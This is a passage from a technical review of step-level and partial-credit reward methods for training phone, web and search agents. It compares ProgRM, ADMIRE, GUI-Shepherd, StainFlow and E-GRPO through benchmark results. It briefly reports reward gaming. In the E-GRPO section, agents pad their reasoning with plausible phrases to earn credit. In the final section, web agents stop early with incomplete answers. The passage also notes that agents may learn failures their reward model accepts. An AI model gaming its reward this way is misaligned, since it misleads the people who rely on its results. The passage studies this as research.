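| Agent | Success rate | All 150 tasks | Navigation (59) | Actions within an article (51) | Questions (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 56.00% | 84 | 37 | 43 | 4 |
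| Outcome model | 58.67% | 88 | 43 | 40 | 5 |
| Progress model, recipe labels | 59.33% | 89 | 41 | 42 | 6 |
| Progress model, benchmark milestones | 62.00% | 93 | 43 | 45 | 5 |

With automatic labels, the progress model beat the outcome model by one task out of 150. GUI-R1, a method that rewards each action for matching a known successful attempt, completed 87 tasks, one fewer than the outcome model. A prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 84.

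The benchmark's own milestones gave a larger advantage of five tasks over the outcome model. *PROGRM* reports no repeated runs or error bars, so chance could explain this too. In the most favourable case, the higher-scoring agent completed every task that the other did and five more. If two equally good agents differed on only five tasks, all five would favour the same agent about 6% of the time. Training again with a different random seed could also change the totals.

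The benchmark's milestone rewards measure how far the agents got on every task, including those they did not finish. The average total per task was 2.35 with the outcome model, 2.37 with recipe labels and 2.39 with benchmark milestones. If each milestone is worth one point, the gains over the outcome model amount to about three and six extra milestones over the whole test set. One might expect a method that preserved many useful steps in failed attempts to improve this total by more.

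The highest success rate, 67.33% (101 tasks), came from training with the benchmark-milestone version for about 30,000 steps instead of 20,000. The agent was still improving, but the researchers did not report a longer run with the outcome model. The 101 tasks cannot be fairly compared with the outcome model's 88, which came after only 20,000 steps.

### Mistaken verdicts

*PROGRM* also compares the reward models as judges of success, using the benchmark's checks as the correct answers. The figures are percentages of all the attempts each model judged:

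| Reward model | Successes accepted | Successes rejected | Failures rejected | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 54.00% | 4.67% | 19.33% | 22.00% |
| Progress model, recipe labels | 57.33% | 2.00% | 33.33% | 7.33% |
| Progress model, benchmark milestones | 57.33% | 4.67% | 36.67% | 1.33% |

The outcome model wrongly accepted 33 of the 62 failed attempts (53%) and wrongly rejected seven successful ones. Its false success rate was higher than that of most prompted judges in other studies. The progress model with benchmark milestones accepted two of 57 failed attempts. It also rejected seven successful ones, so its advantage as a judge came entirely from accepting fewer failures.

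This complicates *PROGRM*'s explanation of its gains, which is that an outcome model holds the agent back by penalising valuable steps in failed attempts. When the outcome model accepts a failed attempt, it rewards the useful steps along with the mistakes. If it accepted failed attempts as often during training, more than half of them were not penalised.

A simpler explanation is that the progress model gave more accurate verdicts. In the OS-Themis analysis of judge errors, the expected update is proportional to the share of successes that a judge accepts minus the share of failures it accepts. That difference is 0.39 for the outcome model, 0.79 for recipe labels and 0.89 for benchmark milestones. The analysis assumes pass-or-fail rewards, so it does not describe progress rewards exactly, but it suggests that the outcome model gave a much weaker signal than an accurate judge of final outcomes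 would.

Both explanations can be true, because the outcome model still marked 29 unsuccessful attempts as failures, and some of these surely contained useful steps. The appendix shows one such attempt, in which the progress estimate rises after the fourth and fifth actions while the outcome model correctly marks the attempt as a failure.

The failures on tasks within articles support the accuracy explanation more directly. These tasks account for the whole five-task advantage of benchmark milestones over the outcome model, and the agent completed three fewer of them after reinforcement learning with the outcome model than after supervised training alone. The researchers examined the new failures and found wrong actions, such as giving an article a thumbs-down when the instruction asked for a thumbs-up. The outcome model and the recipe-labelled progress model sometimes gave these attempts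 high scores. The recipe-labelled model's high scores are easy to understand, because an agent that does everything right until the last tap has matched most of the recipe.

The error table needs some caution because each reward model seems to have been tested on its own agent's attempts. The successes in each row add up to the number of tasks completed by the agent trained with that model (88, 89 and 93). An agent may have learned to produce failures that its reward model classifies as successes, in which case the training caused some of the outcome model's errors. Testing all three models on the same attempts would avoid this problem.

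The outcome model also learned from far fewer labels: 7,175 attempts with one verdict each, compared with 113,270 separately labelled steps for the progress model. With the batch size of 128 and three passes through the data listed for both models, this comes to about 170 weight updates for the outcome model and 2,650 for the progress model. Getting many labels from each attempt is an advantage of the method. But because the outcome model was only lightly trained, the comparison doesn't show how progress rewards would perform against the best available final verdict.

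*PROGRM* lacks two experiments that would help to separate the explanations. One would train an agent on the benchmark's own pass-or-fail check, which gives accurate verdicts but no partial credit. The other would use the progress model only as a judge at the end of each attempt.

### How well the model tracked progress

The researchers also checked the estimates at steps where the agent reached one of the benchmark's milestones, counting each milestone in a task as an equal share of progress. The average error was 0.036 for the model trained on benchmark milestones, 0.126 for the one trained on recipes and 0.171 for the outcome model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasoned before answering, had an error of 0.177. This test favours the model trained on milestones, because the same equal-share rule produced its training labels. The test still shows that recipes only partly recover the benchmark's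 milestones.

In one successful attempt, the agent searched, went back by mistake and then recovered. ProgRM's progress estimate fell when the agent went back and rose again afterwards. The labelling rule carries progress forward and never lowers it for a backward step, so the model must have learned to recognise the setback from the screen or the list of actions. The drop gives the mistake a negative reward even though the attempt succeeds, while a single final score would have treated it like the correct steps.

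### Repetition and the longer window

The best evidence that step-level credit changed the agent's behaviour is a fall in useless repetition. The researchers counted failures in which the agent kept repeating an action, such as scrolling, without getting closer to the goal. These failures were less common after training with the progress model than after supervised training or training with the outcome model. A repeated scroll adds no progress, so it gets no reward from the progress model, whereas a final score rewards every scroll in an accepted attempt. This is a benefit of withholding credit from useless steps rather than of protecting useful ones. More accurate verdicts on whole attempts may also have contributed, if the outcome model had been accepting repetitive failures.

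The way a reward divides up progress also matters. With $k=3$, where each step earned the gain over the last three steps, the success rate fell to 54.00%, or 81 tasks, which is 12 fewer than with $k=1$ and three fewer than before reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that a longer window is unsuitable for ordinary phone tasks and might help only where attempts are very long or single actions achieve very little.

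In the failed orchid attempt, if progress before the start counts as zero, the longer window changes the rewards from 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0 to 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so both scrolls now earn a reward. The longer window can also reward delay. Suppose the agent has searched, opened the article and tapped the bookmark icon, and needs only to open the list. Opening it at once earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and ends the task. If the agent scrolls twice first, the scrolls earn 0.5 and 0.25, and opening the list then earns 0.25. With the discount of 0.9 per action, the slower route is worth 0.93, compared with 0.75 for finishing at once. With $k=1$, finishing at once is worth 0.25, and the same delay lowers this to 0.20.

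## Milestones and step-by-step judges for phone agents

ProgRM's recipes stay the same throughout reinforcement learning. ADMIRE (Adaptive Milestone Reward), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in February 2026, generates its milestones during training and revises them as the agent improves. Several other projects have a judge rate each step instead of using a reference route.

### Milestones that change during training

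ADMIRE starts with no milestones. In each round of training, the agent attempts four tasks eight times each, and a program checks which attempts succeeded. After the first success on a task, GPT-4o reads the actions and screenshots and writes a short list of essential steps. For the orchid task, the milestones might match ProgRM's recipe: search, open the article, tap the bookmark icon and open the list. GPT-4o replaces names, dates and similar details with placeholders so that the milestones fit other versions of the task.

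When the agent succeeds again, GPT-4o compares the new attempt with the existing list of milestones. It is instructed to change the list only if the new attempt shows a clearly shorter or more precise route. For example, the milestones should change if the agent learns to use a search bar instead of scrolling.

GPT-4o would be too slow to check every step against the milestones, so Sentence-BERT does this. It is a small model that turns a sentence into a vector, and sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. At step $t$ the system compares the description of the agent's action, $a_t$, with the next milestone the agent has not yet reached, $m$:

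$$s_t = \frac{\psi(a_t)\cdot\psi(m)}{\|\psi(a_t)\|\,\|\psi(m)\|},$$

where $\psi$ is the encoder. If $s_t$ is above 0.75, the agent has reached the milestone and the system moves on to the next one. This order rule prevents an agent from getting credit for later milestones after skipping one, as it can with ProgRM's labels.

Zheng and colleagues tested the matching on 500 pairs of milestones and actions that people had labelled. Sentence-BERT was right 81.3% of the time and took 11 seconds, while GPT-4o was right 85.4% of the time and took 780 seconds. Milestones must be matched in order, so after a missed match, no later milestone counts until the agent matches the missed one. The matching compares only text, so a tap that the phone failed to register could still count.

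### What a failed attempt earns

ADMIRE uses different formulas for successful and failed attempts. In a successful attempt, a step that reaches a milestone earns $s_t$ and every other step earns nothing, so the agent gets no extra reward for pointless scrolling on the way. In a failed attempt, every step earns a base reward for how far the attempt got, and milestone steps earn a bonus:

$$R_{\mathrm{mil}}(t) = \frac{k}{K} + \begin{cases} 0.5\,s_t & \text{if step } t \text{ reaches a milestone,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

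Here $K$ is the number of milestones for the task and $k$ is the number that the attempt reached. The system multiplies this reward by a weight, adds 1 at each step if the attempt succeeded, and subtracts 0.5 at any step with an invalid action. The weight starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1% per epoch, to about 0.11 after 100 epochs. A version of GRPO then compares each step's reward with the average over all steps in all eight attempts.

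Take the failed attempt from the ProgRM example, in which the agent searches, scrolls, opens the article and scrolls again. It reaches two of the four milestones. If both matches have a similarity of 0.9, the four steps earn 0.95, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.5 before weighting, and 0.285, 0.15, 0.285 and 0.15 after it. Suppose every attempt in the group has four steps, each success goes straight through the milestones, and the other failures reach none. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantages in the failed attempt are:

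| Successes among the eight attempts | Search, open the article | Scrolls | Every step, with outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.26 | +0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.10 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| 4 | −0.38 | −0.51 | −0.50 |

ADMIRE therefore protects useful steps mainly on tasks that the agent rarely completes. With the starting weight, a step in a failed attempt can earn at most 0.45, while every valid step in a successful attempt earns at least 1. Once successful attempts make up 45% of the steps in a group, no step in a failed attempt can earn an above-average reward. In the group with no successes, the agent learns from having found the article, which it could not do from outcome rewards alone, but it also becomes more likely to repeat the scrolls in that attempt.

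The paper's text defines $k$ as the milestone total for the attempt, and the example uses this definition. But the pseudocode uses the number of milestones reached so far, which would give the first scroll a base reward of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

None of this helps on a task the agent has never completed, because the task has no milestones yet. By epoch 100, 83.8% of the training tasks had milestones, and by the end of training 92.7% did.

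### How much ADMIRE helped

Zheng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads screenshots, on AndroidWorld. They also tested the agents on MobileMiniWob++, a set of 92 short tasks in a single simulated app, which they had not used in training. In this comparison, GPT-4o provided the process reward by judging whether each step helped.

| Reward | 7B, AndroidWorld | 7B, MobileMiniWob++ | 3B, AndroidWorld | 3B, MobileMiniWob++ |
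|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 32.8% | 57.6% | 18.1% | 52.1% |
| Outcome | 39.7% | 51.1% | 26.7% | 55.6% |
| Process, judged by GPT-4o | 36.2% | 58.8% | 27.5% | 54.3% |
| ADMIRE | 44.0% | 61.1% | 31.0% | 57.6% |

The larger model completed 38 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks before reinforcement learning, 46 with outcome reward, 42 with process reward and 51 with ADMIRE. The paper marks ADMIRE's results as statistically significant but does not name the test, and its five-task lead over outcome reward is small for a benchmark of this size.

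Splitting the results by difficulty shows larger changes. On hard tasks, outcome reward lowered the 7B model's success rate from 14.3% to 9.5%, process reward left it unchanged and ADMIRE raised it to 19.0%. Zheng and colleagues infer that sparse rewards can damage what a model already knows. Their appendix does not give the number of tasks in each tier, but the percentages fit 63 easy, 32 medium and 21 hard tasks. In that case, the model completed three hard tasks before training, two after training with outcome reward and four after training with ADMIRE, so the apparent damage is a single task.

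The tier results also do not add up to the overall results for every method. ADMIRE's tiers total 51 tasks, which matches its overall result, but the tiers for outcome reward total 42 instead of 46, and those for process reward total 40 instead of 42. The breakdown may come from different runs or checkpoints, and it makes the two baselines look worse than the main results do.

The ablations are more informative about partly successful attempts. Removing the base reward $k/K$ from failed attempts hurt performance more than any other change. As the text defines it, this reward is the same for every step of an attempt, so it ranks whole attempts by how far they got but cannot separate a useful search from a pointless scroll. This suggests that ADMIRE's gains came more from grading failed attempts than from identifying useful steps within them, although the base reward as defined in the pseudocode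 also carries some information about steps. Adding the same base reward to successful attempts made results worse. Keeping the weight at 0.3 throughout training did no harm.

Updating the milestones mattered less than having them at all. With fixed milestones written by people, the 7B model scored 41.4% on AndroidWorld, solving three fewer tasks than with adaptive milestones, but it did better on MobileMiniWob++ (63.0% against 61.1%). The average difference across the two benchmarks was 0.4 percentage points. The smaller model gained about two points on average from adaptive milestones. In one note-deleting task, the agent kept reaching the first two fixed milestones but seldom reached the later ones, presumably because its route had changed and the order rule blocked them.

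Tests outside phones support ADMIRE more consistently. Zheng and colleagues used three reinforcement learning algorithms to train agents built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, the game of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. ADMIRE beat outcome reward in all six comparisons, by 2.3 to 8.6 percentage points. It also added little training time. On AndroidWorld, an epoch took 188 seconds with ADMIRE, compared with 167 with outcome reward and 388 with GPT-4o judging every step.

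### A step judge trained on human labels

GPT-4o's weak results as a step judge may be due more to GPT-4o than to the difficulty of judging steps. Five months before ADMIRE, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Shepherd*, trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 52,000 human-labelled steps. Half of the steps came from full attempts in AndroidWorld, and half were single steps in a wider range of apps. Annotators marked whether each action helped or hindered the task, and the researchers dropped cases the annotators were unsure about. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, and the judge learned to produce an explanation before its verdict.

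During reinforcement learning, each step's reward combined the judge's verdict with a term for valid formatting, but had no term for completing the task. An agent that opens the right article therefore earns the same reward for that step whether or not it later taps the bookmark icon. The researchers trained the agent with PPO and initialized PPO's value network with the judge's weights.

The agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 38 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks before training (32.8%). It completed 43 after PPO with outcome rewards (37.0%) and 47 with the step judge (40.5%). A method based on GRPO and outcome rewards also completed 43. Some of the four-task lead could come from the value network if the outcome version did not start from the same weights. The judge had learned from 26,000 steps in the AndroidWorld environment, so it might help less in unfamiliar apps.

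Chen and colleagues tested the importance of accurate labels without any reinforcement learning. The agent proposed three actions at each step, and the judge picked one. They estimated the accuracy of each set of labels from a sample of 100:

| Source of labels | Accuracy of labels | Accuracy of the trained judge | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | – | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 86% | 86.3% | 33.6% |
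| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 92% | 89.7% | 34.4% |
| People | 98% | 94.9% | 36.2% |

Each improvement in the labels went with a better judge and a better agent, though the agent completed only three more tasks with human labels than with GPT-4o's basic ones. Label quality may be one reason step rewards helped here but did worse than outcome rewards with Zheng and colleagues' larger model.

The papers also differ in agent, algorithm and starting point. Chen and colleagues list Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 22.0% on AndroidWorld without training, while Zheng and colleagues give 32.8% for the same model, probably because they measure it after a warm-up phase. This gap between baselines is larger than any gain from changing the reward, so a fair comparison has to train the same agent with each kind of reward.

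### Several step rewards compared on one agent

*StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared outcome reward alone with four kinds of step reward by training Qwen3-VL-8B on AndroidWorld tasks. One of the four was the paper's own method, also called StainFlow, which follows the things a task mentions instead of a list of milestones.

For the orchid task, a vision-language model might list the WikiHow app, the article and the bookmark icon. At each step it checks which of these are visible. A visible entity gets a "stain concentration" equal to the model's confidence in recognising it. Once the entity disappears, its concentration halves at each step, or falls to 80% of its previous value for things that tend to stay relevant, such as the app. An article recognised with confidence 0.9 would have a concentration of 0.45 one step after the agent left the page and about 0.23 after two.

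High or changing concentrations mark a step as a possible key step. With the published settings any change is enough, so nearly every step qualifies, and a second check has to do most of the filtering. For this check, the model looks at the step, its neighbours and any other steps where the same entities were prominent or changing, even if they are far apart. It accepts the step only if it establishes something new about the task. The step reward is

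$$\hat r_t = 0.4\,c_t + 0.6\,n_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the weighted average concentration and $n_t$ is 1 for an accepted key step and 0 otherwise. Training then adds this to the usual outcome advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)} + 0.5\,\frac{\hat r_{i,t}-\mathrm{mean}(\hat r)}{\mathrm{std}(\hat r)}.$$

The second mean and standard deviation cover every step of every attempt in the group. If one of eight attempts succeeds, each failed attempt starts with an advantage of −0.38, so a step in it gets a positive advantage if its reward is more than 0.76 standard deviations above average. The threshold rises to two standard deviations if four attempts succeed, and to more than five if seven do. As with ADMIRE, useful steps are protected most on tasks the agent usually fails. If every attempt fails, only the second term remains, and the agent can still learn from it.

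In the results below, two models, one with 9 billion parameters and one with 27 billion, produce the step rewards. GUI-Critic-R1 is a separate model that judges each action from the current screen and a short context.

| Step reward | AndroidWorld success, 9B model | AndroidWorld success, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| None, before reinforcement learning | 48.3% | – |
| None, outcome reward only | 54.3% | – |
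| GUI-Critic-R1 | 56.0% | – |
| ADMIRE's milestones | 56.9% | 57.8% |
| OS-Themis's milestones | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| StainFlow | 60.3% | 62.3% |

Every kind of step reward did better than outcome reward alone. The gains ranged from two tasks for GUI-Critic-R1 to about nine for StainFlow with the larger model. OS-Themis had used its milestones only to reach final verdicts, but as step rewards they produced most of the gain that StainFlow did.

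The comparison is less fair to ADMIRE because it left out ADMIRE's method for crediting failed attempts and tested only its milestones. Hao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to milestone steps and 0 to all others, so failed attempts did not get the base reward $k/K$, which mattered most in the original ablation.

Hao and colleagues attribute StainFlow's lead to how it separates successful attempts from failed ones. With the larger model, steps in successful attempts earned 0.81 on average and steps in failed ones earned 0.39, so failed attempts still got some credit for partial progress. But the size of the gap between these averages does not predict how well the other methods train an agent. OS-Themis had the smallest gap with either model, at 0.14 and 0.09, and still beat ADMIRE and GUI-Critic-R1.

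The ablations suggest that even a crude signal can help. An agent rewarded only for having relevant entities on the screen, currently or recently, completed 65 tasks, two more than with outcome reward, even though its failed attempts earned a reward of 0.62 per step. Replacing the search for distant evidence with a fixed window of one step on either side reduced the number of tasks StainFlow completed from 70 to 67.

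### Judging a step by its subgoal

The amount of context also matters in the method that Shang and colleagues published in October 2026. At each step, their agent writes what it intends to do. A judge, Qwen3.6-27B, reads these statements and divides the finished attempt into groups of consecutive steps that share a subgoal, such as opening the privacy settings. The groups are based on what the agent was trying to do, so an agent that takes an unusual route does not lose credit for missing a milestone.

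The judge labels each action in two ways: whether it worked, and how it contributed to the subgoal. A fixed table turns the two labels into a score. A completed action earns 1 if it was decisive, 0.8 if it was useful and efficient, 0.4 if it was reasonable exploration, 0.2 if it was redundant and 0 if it was harmful. The judge scores each group in the same way for its contribution to the task, then revises the group scores after seeing all the groups. The final reward for a step is

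$$r_t = r_t^{\mathrm{act}}\left(0.1 + 0.9\,r^{\mathrm{group}}\right).$$

A useful, efficient action earns 0.66 in a group that also scores 0.8, but only 0.22 in a redundant group that scores 0.2, so a well-executed step towards a pointless subgoal earns little. Training combines these rewards with the outcome using the same formula as StainFlow.

In one attempt, the agent was supposed to turn on the Do Not Track setting in Chrome but never did. The judge still scored opening the settings and then the privacy section as useful. It treated opening a wrong page as exploration, gave credit for going back, and gave 0 to the agent's premature claim to have finished.

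However, the judge is unreliable on ordinary steps. It agreed with human labels on 81.2% of key steps in desktop attempts, compared with 67–71% for the same model under two standard prompts. But on a benchmark where people had labelled every step, it found only 57% of the wrong steps, and 69% of the steps it marked as wrong were ones people had accepted. When Shang and colleagues ran StainFlow on this benchmark, almost 89% of the steps it marked as wrong were acceptable. A step judge can therefore also over-penalise useful steps, even in successful attempts.

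The reinforcement learning tests used desktop tasks, not phone tasks. Shang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on tasks in Chrome and in LibreOffice's presentation and spreadsheet programs, then evaluated each trained agent three times on 140 tasks. The average success rate was 22.6% before reinforcement learning, 30.4% with outcome reward and 34.5% with the adaptive groups. Results varied by five to six points between evaluations of the same agent, more than the 4.1-point gain over outcome reward. Most of the extra successes were on the 75 training tasks. On the other 65, the average number completed rose from about four to six.

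Step rewards gave no benefit when the judge's context was poorly chosen. On presentation tasks, outcome reward alone averaged 41.6%. Adding step rewards from a judge that was given fixed windows of five screenshots lowered the average to 38.1%. Putting the whole attempt in one group left it at 41.6%, and adaptive groups raised it to 43.3%. These differences are also within the variation between evaluations, but they give no reason to expect that any step reward will beat a good final verdict.

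### What each method needs before it can give credit

| Method | Main requirement | Step credit on a task the agent has never completed |
|---|---|---|
| ADMIRE | A success on the same task, and a reliable way to recognise it | No |
| GUI-Shepherd | 52,000 human labels | Yes |
| StainFlow | A vision-language model that checks every screenshot | Yes |
| Adaptive groups | A strong judge that reads the whole attempt | Yes |

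ADMIRE costs the least to run, and its milestones are plain text that a researcher can read and correct. Its main weakness is that it needs a first success on each task, though people can write milestones for tasks that don't have one yet. Fixed human-written lists performed almost as well as the adaptive ones on average, but writing them for thousands of tasks would take a lot of work.

Human step labels remove the need for a successful attempt, but researchers have to pay for them in advance, and a judge trained on them may not work on new apps. Prompted judges need neither labels nor successful attempts, but they do need information about how the apps work. When Shang and colleagues examined 65 key steps on which their judge disagreed with people, the most common cause (27 cases) was that the judge lacked information about the correct menu, setting or syntax. Running a judge after each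 attempt need not slow training much if it runs in the background. Their judge reduced the attempts collected per hour from 92 to 88 when run this way, and to 60 when the agent had to wait for it.

### Partial credit in an industrial phone agent

Phone makers have started to combine these ideas. The agent in vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) practises on hundreds of real phones with current apps, live networks and signed-in accounts. A language model judges each attempt several times, and a majority vote decides the score. Instead of pass or fail, the attempt gets

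$$R(\tau) = 0.5\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{done}}}{N_{\mathrm{nec}}} + 0.5\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{nec}}}{T},$$

where $N_{\mathrm{nec}}$ is the number of subgoals the judge considers necessary, $N_{\mathrm{done}}$ is the number the agent reached and $T$ is the number of steps it took. The first term measures progress. The second is meant to discourage detours, though it can also favour an attempt that stops early. If the orchid task has four necessary subgoals, finishing in five steps earns 0.9, and reaching two subgoals in five steps earns 0.65.

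The judge also rates every step. A necessary step gets +1, a harmless but useless one gets 0, and one that takes the task off course gets −1. Each step's advantage is the sum of two equally weighted parts: the attempt's score compared with other attempts at the task, and the step's rating compared with other steps in the same attempt.

Suppose a failed attempt has four necessary steps, each rated +1, and then one rated −1 that takes it off course. The average rating is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so the necessary steps get +0.5 and the last one gets −2. The necessary steps become more likely as long as the attempt's score is less than half a standard deviation below the group's average. But if an agent took only necessary steps and ran out of time, all the ratings would be equal and no step would get a bonus. In an attempt made up mostly of −1 steps, a useless step rated 0 would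 be above average and would get a bonus.

vivo AI Lab does not use this partial credit in every group. It discards groups whose success rate is outside a useful range, including those in which every attempt fails, and may use earlier successes on the same task instead. The failures can still contribute to supervised training. If an agent did everything correctly up to some point but could not finish, a stronger model rewrites the instruction to match what the agent achieved. In one example, an agent compared the price of headphones in two shops but could not place the order because the account had no payment method. The system keeps the steps up to the comparison and changes the task to comparing the prices. The useful steps then belong to a successful attempt, so nothing penalises them.

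The finished agent scored 84.9% on AndroidWorld, compared with 71.1% for the model it started from. On the company's own benchmark of 150 requests on real phones, it scored 87.4%, compared with 82.3% for the best competing model. That benchmark gives no partial credit, on the grounds that a mostly finished task is no use to the user.

Reinforcement learning on live devices accounts for part of the improvement. It raised success on an easier internal benchmark from 74.9% to 82.0%, while training on previously recorded attempts lowered it to 73.9%. No ablation removes the step ratings or replaces the trajectory formula with a pass-or-fail score, so it is unknown how much partial credit contributed.

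The closest experiment kept the reward definition and changed only how the judge applied it. In one version the judge gave a single overall verdict, and in the other it checked specific conditions, each against a particular screenshot, and repeated the process five times. The second version raised success on the main benchmark from 72.5% to 77.4%.

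## Partial credit for incomplete results in web, search and coding tasks

A designer can give partial credit by letting each trajectory's single score fall between failure and success. This requires no judge to score individual steps and no change to the training algorithm.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*, give the example of a question about who directed the 1997 film starring the actor who won an Oscar for *The Revenant*. A search agent has to identify Leonardo DiCaprio, then *Titanic*, then the director. Suppose all eight attempts in a GRPO group name the wrong director. With pass-or-fail scores, every attempt gets 0 and the weights do not change. If the score is instead the share of the two intermediate facts that the agent found, the advantages are:

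| Facts found | Attempts | Graded score | Advantage, pass or fail | Advantage, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and film | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1.98 |
| Actor only | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.54 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |

Graded scoring restores a training signal, so the searches that led to *Titanic* now become more likely. It doesn't improve credit assignment within an attempt, because every step still shares one advantage. The wrong final answer in the best attempt therefore also gets +1.98, and some researchers object to reinforcing failed attempts at all. A sensible first query in one of the worst four attempts gets −0.90, whereas pass-or-fail scoring would have neither rewarded nor penalised it.

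That signal can determine whether an agent learns anything. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes agents trained to answer questions using a memory. When only exactly correct answers were rewarded, the reward stayed at 0 for several hundred training steps. After a switch to the F1 word-overlap score, the average task reward was 0.23 by the fifth step and varied between attempts. But F1 does not prevent over-penalisation, which Wu and colleagues measured in search agents already rewarded by F1.

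### E-GRPO and the entities behind a question

E-GRPO (Entity-aware Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in October 2025, bases partial credit on the entities used to generate training questions. A question generator typically starts with named entities, such as people, ships or prizes, and replaces them with vague descriptions. Other projects then keep only the question and answer, but Zhao and colleagues also kept the entities and counted how many the agent mentioned in its reasoning.

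Let $\gamma_i$ be the share of a question's entities that attempt $i$ mentions, and $\gamma_{\max}$ the highest share in the group. The reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ \alpha\,\gamma_i/\gamma_{\max} & \text{if the answer is wrong,}\\ 0 & \text{if the attempt breaks the format or runs too long.}\end{cases}$$

With the default weight $\alpha = 0.3$, a wrong answer earns at most 0.3. Suppose one wrong attempt in a group of eight is a near miss that mentions every entity, and the other wrong attempts mention none:

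| Correct answers in the group | Near miss, pass or fail | Near miss, E-GRPO | Other wrong attempts, E-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 | −0.38 | +0.41 | −0.49 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −1.14 |

Partial credit best protects the wrong attempts that earn it on tasks the agent usually fails, as step rewards do for phone agents. Wrong attempts that earn no credit are penalised more than under pass-or-fail scoring, and so are any useful steps in them.

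When every answer in a group is wrong, $\alpha$ and $\gamma_{\max}$ have no effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt mentions a single entity out of ten and the others mention none, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

Mentioning the entities is a reasonable sign of progress. On 1,939 questions, correct attempts mentioned more of them on average than wrong attempts, while the reverse was true on 487. But a mention does not prove that the agent found anything. One question describes a naval officer who led a polar expedition, proposed an international research programme and won a British medal. The answer is Karl Weyprecht, but an agent trained with ordinary GRPO named his co-leader, Julius von Payer. That attempt mentioned two of the three entities, including the medal, which the agent had named only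 as an example of what to look for. E-GRPO would still have given the attempt a reward of 0.2 if another attempt had mentioned all three.

Zhao and colleagues chose exact text matching partly because, in early experiments with a language model as the matcher, the agent earned credit by padding its reasoning with plausible phrases without naming the right entities. They also ignored entities that appeared only in search results, since an agent can retrieve a fact and never use it. Adding five to ten alternative phrasings for each entity improved results on three of four benchmarks by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points.

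*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) sets a stricter condition. The agent has to identify the hidden entities in its final response, support the facts with citations and connect them to the answer, so planning to look up a medal would earn no credit.

### How much E-GRPO helped

Zhao and colleagues tested E-GRPO on eleven benchmarks. Seven contain ordinary factual questions, and four require long research on the web. They first trained each model on demonstrations and then applied reinforcement learning with 1,000 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a single try:

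| Benchmark | 7B, GRPO | 7B, E-GRPO | 30B, GRPO | 30B, E-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven factual sets, stored Wikipedia | 61.4 | 64.2 | – | – |
| Seven factual sets, live web | 66.2 | 67.8 | – | – |
| GAIA | 33.0 | 36.9 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| BrowseComp | 6.3 | 9.3 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 17.5 | 18.1 | 25.7 | 26.4 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 40.7 | 42.0 | 45.3 | 46.7 |

E-GRPO did better in every row, but the gains with the larger model are small. On the 103 GAIA questions tested, the difference is a single question. The eight research comparisons are not independent, because they come from only two pairs of trained agents.

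When the agents had three tries at each GAIA question, the gain grew to seven questions for the smaller model and three for the larger. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding incomplete attempts preserves a wider variety of approaches. The larger E-GRPO agent also made fewer tool calls during training.

Scores on all four research benchmarks rose as the bonus weight $\alpha$ went from 0 to 0.3, and most fell again at 0.5. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large bonus distracts the agent from getting the answer right. Since $\alpha$ has no effect in all-fail groups, the difference between 0.3 and 0.5 must come from questions that the agent sometimes answers correctly. On those questions, a weight of 0.5 can give a near miss a positive advantage even when three of the eight answers are right. Reducing the weight to zero over the first 60 of 80 training steps gave no clear benefit.

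Some later methods for search agents score individual steps instead. *EG-GRPO* (2026) describes one called STAMP, which credits the first search that retrieves a piece of supporting evidence.

### Answers with several fields

Many web tasks ask for several facts at once, such as the submission deadline for each track of a conference. Under exact match, an agent that gets four of five fields right scores zero. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (June 2026) found that exact match gave a non-zero score to only 95 of 1,456 training attempts (6.5%). A language model grader gave a non-zero score to 28 of 80 (35%), although the two samples are too different for a precise comparison.

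The study trained an 8-billion-parameter web agent with GRPO, using the reward

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{process}}.$$

The first term of the reward gives credit field by field, and the others reward valid formatting and productive tool use. The best trained agent gave an answer to 96.0% of the 150 test questions, up from 50.7% before training, but it answered only 33.3% fully correctly, up from 22.0%. The study trained no agent on exact match for comparison, so the contribution of partial credit is unknown.

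The agents also stopped early with well-formed but incomplete answers. In 14% of imperfect attempts before training, the agent answered before using half of its rounds and had found less than 60% of the required items. After training, this share was 28–39%, depending on the training data. Part of this increase is to be expected, because before training, the agent often gave no answer at all.

The reward gave agents an incentive to stop early. One question asked for the Angry Birds animated series from 2022 to 2024. Two trained agents each found two of the seven items, stopped after five and seven of their sixteen rounds, and earned 1.58 out of a possible 1.8. That included 0.78 for correctness, probably because the scoring rule gives credit for similar wording. On another question, an agent earned 0.8 for formatting and tool use even though its answer was completely wrong.

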